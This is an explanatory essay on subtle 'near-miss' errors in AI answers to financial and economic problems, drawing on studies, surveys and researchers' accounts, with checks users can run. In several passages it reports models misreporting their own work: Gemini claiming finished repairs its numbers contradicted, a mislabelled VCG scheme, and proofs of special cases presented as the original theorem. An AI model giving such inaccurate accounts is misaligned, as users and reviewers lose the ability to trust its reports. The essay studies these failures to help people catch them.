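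One finance experiment comes close to testing a near-miss error. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university to play investors with set preferences, such as a cautious investor who wants regular dividends. A small model, Llama-3.1 8B, interviewed each participant to learn these preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. The participant ranked the stocks, and the researchers calculated the correlation between that ranking and an expert's, where 1 means the two match and 0 means they are unrelated.

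The average correlation was 0.11 when the adviser knew nothing about the investor, 0.48 when it had correctly learned more than half of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it had not. An adviser that misunderstands the client gives advice suited to a different investor, which seemed to be worse here than giving general information.

Participants barely noticed how good their adviser was. They rated the personalised and general advisers almost identically, and both scored 5.69 out of 7 for competence. They were also more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26).

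The model is old, and misunderstanding may not be the only reason for the poor rankings. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock" during the interview, and this confusion could also have made their later rankings worse.

Presentation affects how people judge advice even when the substance stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote advice on eight financial decisions in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, keeping the recommendation, figures and main reasoning the same. The 285 US adults in the study rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style for clarity and fit, and thought it less likely to mislead or cause harm. But style, source labels and the type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in ratings of quality,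 trust and willingness to follow the advice.

In one study, participants worried less about harm when an established financial principle could settle the decision. Near-miss errors often occur in such decisions, and knowing that a right answer exists may reassure people who never work it out. The study contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether a professional style hides such errors.

Investment advice can also look right because it repeats what the client said. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models base their advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignore age, income and how soon the client will need the money. Someone who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house in two years may receive a portfolio suited to a risk-tolerant investor who won't need the money for decades. They have little reason to object because the portfolio matches the preference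 they stated.

### Three kinds of user

A user who could solve the problem has the best chance of noticing a substitution, but may have to redo much of the work to find it. In *Vibe Physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a particle-physics calculation that he was confident he could do himself. The formula on which all later results depended was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm the error. Claude corrected the formula after he told it which part to derive again.

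Expertise helps less if the expert checks the wrong thing. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, the economist Joshua Gans describes spending 2025 writing papers quickly with AI. He checked the derivations carefully but paid less attention to what each player in a model knows and whether the claimed equilibrium follows. Some of the papers he sent to journals had incomplete equilibrium claims. Working with AI, he was tempted to use more general mathematics than he normally would, and his habit of testing results against intuition no longer worked.

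Gans had less trouble with simplifications that the models announced. In *Working within Reason* (2025), he describes models that proposed ignoring an awkward term to get a clear result. He could reject the proposal because he knew the models could do the full calculation.

The second kind of user can't find the solution but can recognise a good one. In the example of the household that can't borrow, this user couldn't have worked out the spending plan of 40, 70 and 70, but can still see that it beats 40, 60 and 60 because it allows more spending in the last two years and the same in the first. To make that comparison, the user needs to see both plans, but a chatbot normally offers only one.

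Journal referees are often in a similar position, because they judge a finished argument without deriving it themselves. Gans reports that one referee always noticed the faults in his papers, but rarely more than one did. But he could only count the faults that somebody noticed. If each of three referees independently catches a third of the faults, all three will miss about 30% of them.

The third kind of user can neither solve the problem nor recognise a good solution, so they have to rely on tone, reputation or a second opinion. Many people who ask about pensions are probably in this group. How much AI can help also depends on the kind of user. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), Toda argues that a competent person working with a frontier model can outperform current peer review.

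### A proof its author could not check

A user can belong to different groups for different parts of the same problem. In *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* (2026), Diana Weinhold, an applied economist at the London School of Economics, describes producing two economic theorems without being able to check the proofs. ChatGPT 5.4 Pro developed most of the mathematics, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked it and explained it in economic terms. Weinhold passed messages between them 40 to 50 times over about two weeks.

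The theorems concern a conservation buyer who competes with a farmer for land. The usual advice is to buy the parcels with the most ecological value per dollar. According to the theorems, when prices reflect what the land is worth to the farmer, a buyer in a large market does better by choosing the most ecologically valuable parcels and ignoring cost.

The first proof depended on when the farmer would run out of money, but it used the time for a market with no conservation buyer. The buyer's purchases change that time. Suppose six parcels cost 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5, and a farmer with 90 to spend always buys the most expensive one left. Without the conservation buyer, the farmer runs out of money after four purchases. If the conservation buyer takes the parcel that costs 25, the farmer can afford all five of the others, for a total of 80.

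The proof had therefore used a quantity from a slightly different problem. Every AI system involved had the rules of the game in its prompt, but the mistake went unnoticed until a new ChatGPT session, told to look for fatal flaws, found it. Weinhold also knew the rules, but she writes that once the proof became formal, she assumed she had nothing left to contribute, which probably delayed the project by five or six days.

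On another occasion, Weinhold caught an error using only her knowledge of the economics. The same audit rejected a claim in the second proof with a counterexample in which somebody removed a cheap parcel. She saw within thirty seconds that the farmer would never do that, because the farmer always takes the most expensive parcel. The counterexample applied to a different problem, and a five-line argument based on her remark repaired the proof. Although she could not follow the mathematics, she could tell whether it described the right situation once Claude had put it in economic terms.

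She had no such advantage with the numerical work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined later as an auditor, repeatedly reported that its repairs were complete. In one case its table added up to 1.204, but its text gave the total as 1.472. Weinhold concludes that the most reliable checks were crude ones, such as adding up a table. These checks would not have caught the mistake about the farmer's money, because a table based on the wrong date can still add up correctly.

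The proofs may well be right. An independent mathematician who read them had a "general feeling" that they were correct, but this is much weaker evidence than a line-by-line review.

### Why a near miss can cost more than an obvious error

When an error is obvious, people usually discard the answer and lose only the time that takes. Suppose one in twenty obvious errors still affects a decision, and each of those costs $10,000. The average cost is then $500 per obvious error. If four in five near-miss errors affect a decision and each of those costs $2,000, the average is $1,600. Near misses therefore do more harm on average, even though each one that affects a decision costs a fifth as much.

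The cost also grows if nobody notices the error for years. Suppose a saver wants 500,000 at today's prices in thirty years, with a 5% return and 2% inflation. The account must reach about 905,700, which requires saving 13,632 at the end of each year. If a model leaves out inflation, its answer is 7,526 a year, which is only enough to reach 500,000 at future prices.

The saver who follows this advice will see nothing wrong, because every annual statement will match the model's forecast and the account will hold exactly 500,000 after thirty years. That sum will buy only what about 276,000 buys today, 45% less than the saver wanted. The table shows how much the saver would have to put aside each year after discovering the mistake to reach the original goal on time.

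| When the saver discovers the error | Yearly saving needed from then on |
|---|---|
| At the start | 13,632 |
| After 10 years | 19,795 |
| After 20 years | 39,779 |
| After 30 years | Too late |

If the model had recommended 75,260 a year because of a misplaced decimal point, the saver would probably have questioned it immediately.

Some errors never become visible. A couple who followed the more frugal plans in Kotlikoff's test would have lived on less than they could afford, and money left in the bank doesn't look like a mistake. The same can happen with public decisions. Suppose a flood barrier costs 250 today and would prevent damage of 1,000 in thirty years. The benefit is worth 308 today at a discount rate of 4% and 231 at 5%, so the rate determines whether the barrier is worth building. If an adviser uses the wrong rate, the error won't show even if the flood arrives exactly as forecast.

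### How many people use AI for money decisions

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance differ widely. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a 2026 Gallup survey in which three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had used AI tools (about 14% of all adults) and 32% had consulted a professional adviser. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a much higher figure, 55%, from a TD Bank survey of 2,500 consumers. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so neither figure is a firm national estimate.

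Fewer people act on AI's financial advice than ask for it. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), 25% of 1,000 US adults had used AI for their finances in some way. Only 9%, equivalent to more than 20 million US adults, had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

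Many people are wary of AI. Morga (2026) reports for the Associated Press that about three in ten US adults have at least some confidence in its expertise with money, and only 3% have a great deal. This wariness may offer some protection, since people with less trust in AI were less likely to follow its faulty advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### The advice people would otherwise get

Many near-miss errors do little harm, partly because a plan close to the best one is usually almost as good. Suppose a household has 100 to spend over two years, with logarithmic satisfaction and no interest or discounting. The best plan is to spend 50 each year. Spending 55 and then 45 is as satisfying as spending 49.75 in both years, so a 10% error in each amount costs the household only 0.5% of its spending. Spending 60 and then 40 costs it 2%, and spending 75 and then 25 costs it 13%.

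This doesn't apply in the same way to a choice between two options, such as the car loans, because a small error can lead someone to choose the wrong one. Even then, the loss is small if the options are nearly equal in value.

A fair assessment also compares these answers with the advice people would otherwise get, which is often poor. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that human advisers can be expensive, have conflicts of interest and give low-quality advice, and that popular finance books often contain fallacies. Many people take no financial advice.

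To see what AI advice would do, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts about their own finances. They then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers from age 22, updating income, savings and employment every year. The advice would bring most people closer than they are now to the choices recommended in economic theory. Almost everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, and more than 99% would invest in shares, mostly through diversified funds.

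The advice was weaker on the details of financial planning. It relied on simple rules, left retired people spending too little of their savings, and made people cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had money available. Prompts written in the language of economic theory, with full details of the person's situation, reduced these problems, but ordinary users are unlikely to write such prompts.

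These results support using AI for general guidance on saving and investing, at least for people who would otherwise do little of either. They are less reassuring about specific requests. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked several models to recommend stocks and received undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly by how much media attention each company was getting. The simulation also can't show how often a model gets a single loan or annuity calculation wrong. Flawed advice may still help someone who would otherwise have saved nothing, but a wrong recommendation can only hurt a borrower who would have chosen the cheaper loan without help.

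## How users and models can expose the error

Users can often find a near-miss error by checking the answer against their request, without solving the problem again. General warnings to read carefully are unlikely to be enough, since they had only a small effect in RoR-Bench. It makes more sense to ask the model for something specific that the user can check.

### Stating the problem first

Before the model solves anything, the user can have it list the objective, the constraints, the dates and the quantity it will report. A user who knows what the request meant can check this list without doing any mathematics. For the annuity whose first payment is due now, the user can check the date of the last payment. Twenty yearly payments that start today end in 19 years, so a list that puts the last payment in year 20 describes the wrong annuity. For the household that can't borrow, the list should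 include a rule that savings never fall below zero, because a rule that total spending can't exceed total income would still allow borrowing.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a similar comparison into a system that writes mathematical proofs. They had seen models strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. Their system therefore compares the problem statement word by word with the original before it checks the individual steps.

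When GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the proofs, the system accepted 17 of 214 attempts, and experts later accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but even if 16% of the proofs the system accepts were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors among 17. The result is also for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the word-by-word comparison contributed.

Notes for economists from Princeton (2025) recommend splitting a proof into four prompts. The model reads the existing work, writes background notes, designs a strategy and then writes the proof. The advice comes from experience, but the user can compare the work with the request between prompts.

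A correct list doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. After the model solves the problem, the user can ask which step uses each item. If no step uses the borrowing limit, the model has probably left it out.

### A second formulation

The user can also give the request to another person or model that hasn't seen the first answer, and ask only for a formulation. The request should keep its original wording, since the first model's summary may already contain the change. The user then compares the objectives, constraints and dates in the two formulations, which requires enough mathematics to recognise when both describe the same problem.

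As with majority votes, agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share mistakes. Suppose two formulations of a problem each give a wrong answer 20% of the time, and it is always the same wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 6% of matching answers will be wrong. If the second formulation is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, about 14% will be wrong.

Checking the answer in a new conversation with the same model may not be enough to expose the error. An and colleagues initially used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, but it often missed subtle flaws in its own work.

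Comparing two descriptions of the same thing can also expose errors in human work. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes how a Google model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography paper. The paper's definition required two short summaries of a proof to match for every random choice, and the security argument relied on this, but the construction made them match only with high probability. The researchers had told the model to review the paper, then criticise and revise its own review twice.

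### Listing every option in a tiny case

For a small enough version of a problem, the user can list every permitted choice and pick the best with only arithmetic or a short program, but must take the rules from the original request.

Suppose the household that can't borrow earns 1, 3 and 1 units over three years, and spends in whole units, at least one a year. It can spend only 1 in the first year, which leaves six possible plans. If satisfaction each year is the logarithm of spending, multiplying the three amounts ranks the plans correctly.

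| Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 | Product |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 3 |

The best plan is 1, 2, 2. The user can ask the model to apply its original method to these incomes. The textbook method gives 1.67 every year, which is more than the household has in the first year. The method behind the 40, 60, 60 plan gives 1, 1.67 and 1.67, which leaves 0.67 unspent.

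A test case can also be too small to expose the error. If the present-biased person in the food example has only six whole units, then 3, 2, 1 is a best plan in all three versions of the problem. It is better to test the second period alone, when the person has 50 units left. Dividing these into six equal portions gives five ways to split them between the last two periods. Since the present counts twice as much as the future, the score is the square of the portions eaten now times the portions left for later. The scores for eating one to five portions now are 5, 16, 27, 32 and 25. The person therefore eats four portions (33.3 units) and leaves two (16.7), which rules out the 50, 25, 25 plan.

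Woodruff and colleagues report that Gemini refuted a 2015 conjecture with a small counterexample. In the problem, items arrive in random order, and each goes to whoever gains most from it. The conjecture was that adding a copy of an item at the end of the sequence gains no more, on average, than moving the original there. Gemini constructed an example with three items and two recipients and checked all six orders. Summed over the three items, the average gain from copying was 20.43, more than the 20.30 from moving.

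### Limiting cases

*C5*, a lesson on AI and mathematics for economics students, teaches several quick checks. Students try extreme values and familiar special cases, check units and signs, and put the answer back into the original equation. These checks require some knowledge of how the answer should behave.

The checks also catch different errors. In an exercise from the lesson, a consumer should spend half the budget on each of two goods, but the student inverts a price ratio. With a budget of 80 and prices of 1 and 4, the faulty formula gives 4.7 units of the first good and 18.8 of the second. Their total cost is 80, so the budget check passes. But if the price of the first good doubles, the formula raises purchases of it from 4.7 to 8, which fails the sign check.

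The lesson suggests that AI finds perhaps half of the errors students plant and sometimes objects to correct steps. This is a teacher's impression, not backed by published counts.

A limiting case can expose a near-miss error only if the intended and neighbouring problems still have different answers there.

| Possible substitution | Case that reveals nothing | Case that separates the problems |
|---|---|---|
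| First payment in a year, not today | No interest: both annuities are worth 20,000 | A single payment: worth 1,000 today, or 952 if it comes in a year |
| Fixed pension, not one linked to inflation | No inflation: both are worth 2,000 | Inflation of 4%: the linked pension is worth 10,400, the fixed one 2,000 |
| Borrowing allowed | Income of 60 every year: the household spends 60 either way | Income of 1, 100 and 40: first-year spending is 1 without borrowing, 47 with it |

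In the food example, sensible-looking checks can miss the error because they give the same answer whether the model treats the weight on later periods as present bias with commitment, present bias without it or an ordinary discount factor. If the weight is raised from 0.5 to 1 to remove the present bias, the person eats 33.3 units in each period. If the weight is zero, the person eats everything immediately. If the problem is shortened to two periods with the weight still at 0.5, the person eats 66.7 units in the first and 33.3 in the second.

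### Changing one condition

Users can test for the error more reliably by changing the condition that distinguishes the intended problem from the similar one. They can ask what the person in the food example would eat if able to commit to a plan, or what the household would spend if it could borrow.

| Problem the model solved | Original answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Food: no way to commit (intended) | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 50, 25, 25 |
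| Food: plan locked in | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 25, 25 |
| Food: ordinary discount factor | 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 | 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 |
| Household: no borrowing (intended) | 40, 70, 70 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Household: limit ignored | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Household: only the first year capped | 40, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |

In the food example, only the correct answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the first-period amount shows which mistake the model made.

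If allowing the household to borrow doesn't change its plan, the model ignored the borrowing limit. The 40, 60, 60 plan does change, so the user also has to check the size of the change. With borrowing allowed, the household seems to spend 20 more in the first year and no less in later years. That is impossible because a loan has to be repaid, so the original plan must have left 20 unspent.

An unchanged answer can be correct, since the borrowing limit makes no difference to a household whose income comes early enough. The user therefore needs to know whether the condition should matter, but not how to solve the problem. Weinhold knew whether it should matter for the farmer in her model.

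It is best to ask the changed question in a new conversation and keep the rest of the wording the same. In the same conversation, the model's input includes its first answer, and the changed question may act as a hint. Repeating both versions helps separate a real effect from ordinary variation between replies.

*C5* also has students change a condition so that the usual method fails. Suppose a firm with L workers produces L² units, sells them for 1 each, and pays each worker 4. The usual method sets the revenue from one more worker, 2L, equal to the wage, which gives two workers. But with two workers the firm makes its largest possible loss, 4, while with ten it would make a profit of 60. A model that recommends two workers has applied the method without checking that the result is a maximum.

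### Asking for a proof or a disproof

The wording of a request can push a model towards a particular conclusion. When Woodruff and colleagues asked Gemini to prove conjectures that might be false, it often covered gaps with vague arguments. They recommend neutral wording such as "prove or refute". The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* calls this "balanced prompting".

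Woodruff and colleagues report a significant improvement based on their experience, but give no figures. The MathArena results support the advice, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognised many more false statements when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

The same idea works for everyday questions and takes no special skill. A borrower can ask which car loan is better and at what discount rate the choice would reverse, instead of asking a model to confirm that the one-year loan is better. To answer, the model has to discount the payments, which GPT-5 failed to do in Smith's test.

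Neutral wording doesn't prevent a misreading, because a model can also refute the wrong statement, as Claude did in Toda's test.

### Checking formulas with numbers

Woodruff and colleagues also recommend testing formulas numerically. They used this method to find a formula for the radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical objects in physics. At each step, Gemini proposed an expression and wrote a program to evaluate it, and the search software compared the result with a precise reference value. If the program failed, Gemini received the error message. These checks eliminated over 80% of about 600 candidate routes early.

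A numerical test can reject a correct formula as well as a wrong one. Three of the six methods Gemini found were mathematically correct but numerically unstable, because they subtract very large numbers that nearly cancel. The 80% is therefore not the share of formulas that were wrong.

The reference value used to check for a near-miss error has to come from the original request. A simple spreadsheet that discounts each payment from the date in the request is enough to check the annuity.

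### Three ways to develop economic theory with AI

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) compared three ways of checking AI-generated theory, with Claude Opus 4.8 developing the results in each case. The task concerned a grading model in which courses differ in difficulty, so the choices of students and instructors affect how accurately grades measure everyone's ability. Koren asked for a VCG mechanism, in which people report private information and pay for the effect of their reports on others, so that honesty is their best strategy.

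| Method | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One careful pass | The model's own proof-writing rules | Payments to guide students' course choices |
| Adversarial pair | OpenAI's Codex looks for errors, Koren judges its objections, and simulations test the claims | Payments to discourage grade inflation |
| Team of agents | A reviewer can reject results, and the agents mark gaps and run numerical tests | Incentives that don't use money |

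None of the three produced a strict VCG mechanism, perhaps because none exists for this problem. Koren says so, but the adversarial pair had labelled its scheme a VCG mechanism. The scheme may still be useful, but that label made the result a near-miss error.

Codex exposed three of Claude's false claims. One was that a student's choice of course could never bring an advantage in any set of grades, which was true only on average. The team's reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading because always reporting the expected grade scored better than grading honestly (−1.130 against −1.348). Codex also raised false alarms, which Koren had to recognise and dismiss, though he kept no count of them. This method therefore requires someone who can check a specific mathematical objection.

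Koren found that the most polished output, from the single pass, was the least verified. The team's paper looked unfinished because it listed its unproved steps. A reader therefore can't judge from the presentation whether anyone has checked the mathematics. The result doesn't show that polished work contains more errors, because Koren compared only three outputs and the single pass had no outside checks by design.

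Two of the runs also reached essentially the same central formula from different starting points. Koren treats this as reassuring but notes that both runs used the same model. The paper warns that its mathematics is unverified and presents the comparison as a demonstration, not a measurement.

*Smart Scaffolding* (Aldighieri, 2026) describes another system for economic proofs. Its last step checks whether the result answers the original question, and if the system has narrowed the question, it tries another approach. One project aimed to extend a theorem from finite to infinite menus of options. After 577 ChatGPT sessions, the system had proved only versions with extra conditions, and in most attempts it reported that it had failed. Across nine projects, however, at least one false statement passed a review, and only a more focused check exposed it.

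### What a model should do without being asked

Most users will not run these tests on every answer, so the model's own behavior matters. It should request clarification when two readings of a problem would lead to materially different answers. It should also state which version of the problem it solved, mark the steps it hasn't verified and report when it has failed.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions "as appropriate". The remedies for mistakes in execution include expressing uncertainty.

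Near-miss errors can fall under either heading. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as one guideline. These documents describe what OpenAI wants its models to do but don't show how often the models do it.

Woodruff and colleagues give a good example of a model naming the version it solved. They asked Gemini to prove, or make progress on, a conjecture about how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy signal. Gemini stated that the main conjecture remained open, then proved a weaker result that the original paper had left as a question. Because Gemini identified the change, the researchers knew that it had proved the weaker result and not the conjecture.

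In another project, the prompt allowed either a complete proof or partial progress that showed exactly where the argument stalled. The researchers wanted to extend a theorem about networks of predictors to a new kind of prediction. Gemini's first answer contained a stronger claim than expected, but it also included an explicit extra assumption, so the researchers could ask for a version without that assumption. Gemini later found an error they had missed. After further revisions, they had a theorem with a weaker bound and more acceptable assumptions.

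They credit this prompt with producing rigorous proofs but did not measure its effect. The episode still shows why a model should disclose any extra assumption, so that it can be corrected. A hidden assumption may end up in the final theorem. MathArena's scoring also favors disclosure, giving a silent repair half as much credit as an open rejection.

Marking unverified steps is harder, since a model can't mark an error it doesn't recognise. Gemini once applied an inequality to the wrong class of functions and defended this step when the researchers objected. It conceded only after writing out a proof, in which they found the line with the reversed inequality. Asking for a proof of one doubtful step may therefore work better than asking whether the model is sure, but only if the user can read the proof.

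A model can also help by indicating when it has no solution. The Decoder reports that Aletheia can do this, which saves researchers the time they would spend checking a bad solution.

### The cost of questions and caveats

Being asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome, so a model should ask only when the expected loss from guessing is larger than the trouble of answering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the wrong start date for an annuity. A wrong date changes the value by 623, so the expected loss is about 62, which easily justifies a short question. Counting leap years changes the value by only about 4, so with the same 10% chance of error the expected loss is about 0.4, and the model should continue without asking.

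The model can often answer each reading of the problem instead of asking the user which one they meant. This works when there are only two or three readings and each is quick to solve. Before a task that will take hours, asking is usually better, because a wrong reading could waste all the work.

Caveats also lose their value if every answer has one. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If the model adds a caveat to all 100, the caveats don't help the user find the 10 wrong ones. If it adds caveats to only 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, an answer with a caveat has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5% for an answer without one.

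A caveat should also be specific. One line, such as "This assumes the first payment comes in a year; if it comes today, add 5%," is enough for the user to correct the answer without asking again. A user who reads only "Please verify this result" doesn't know what to look for.
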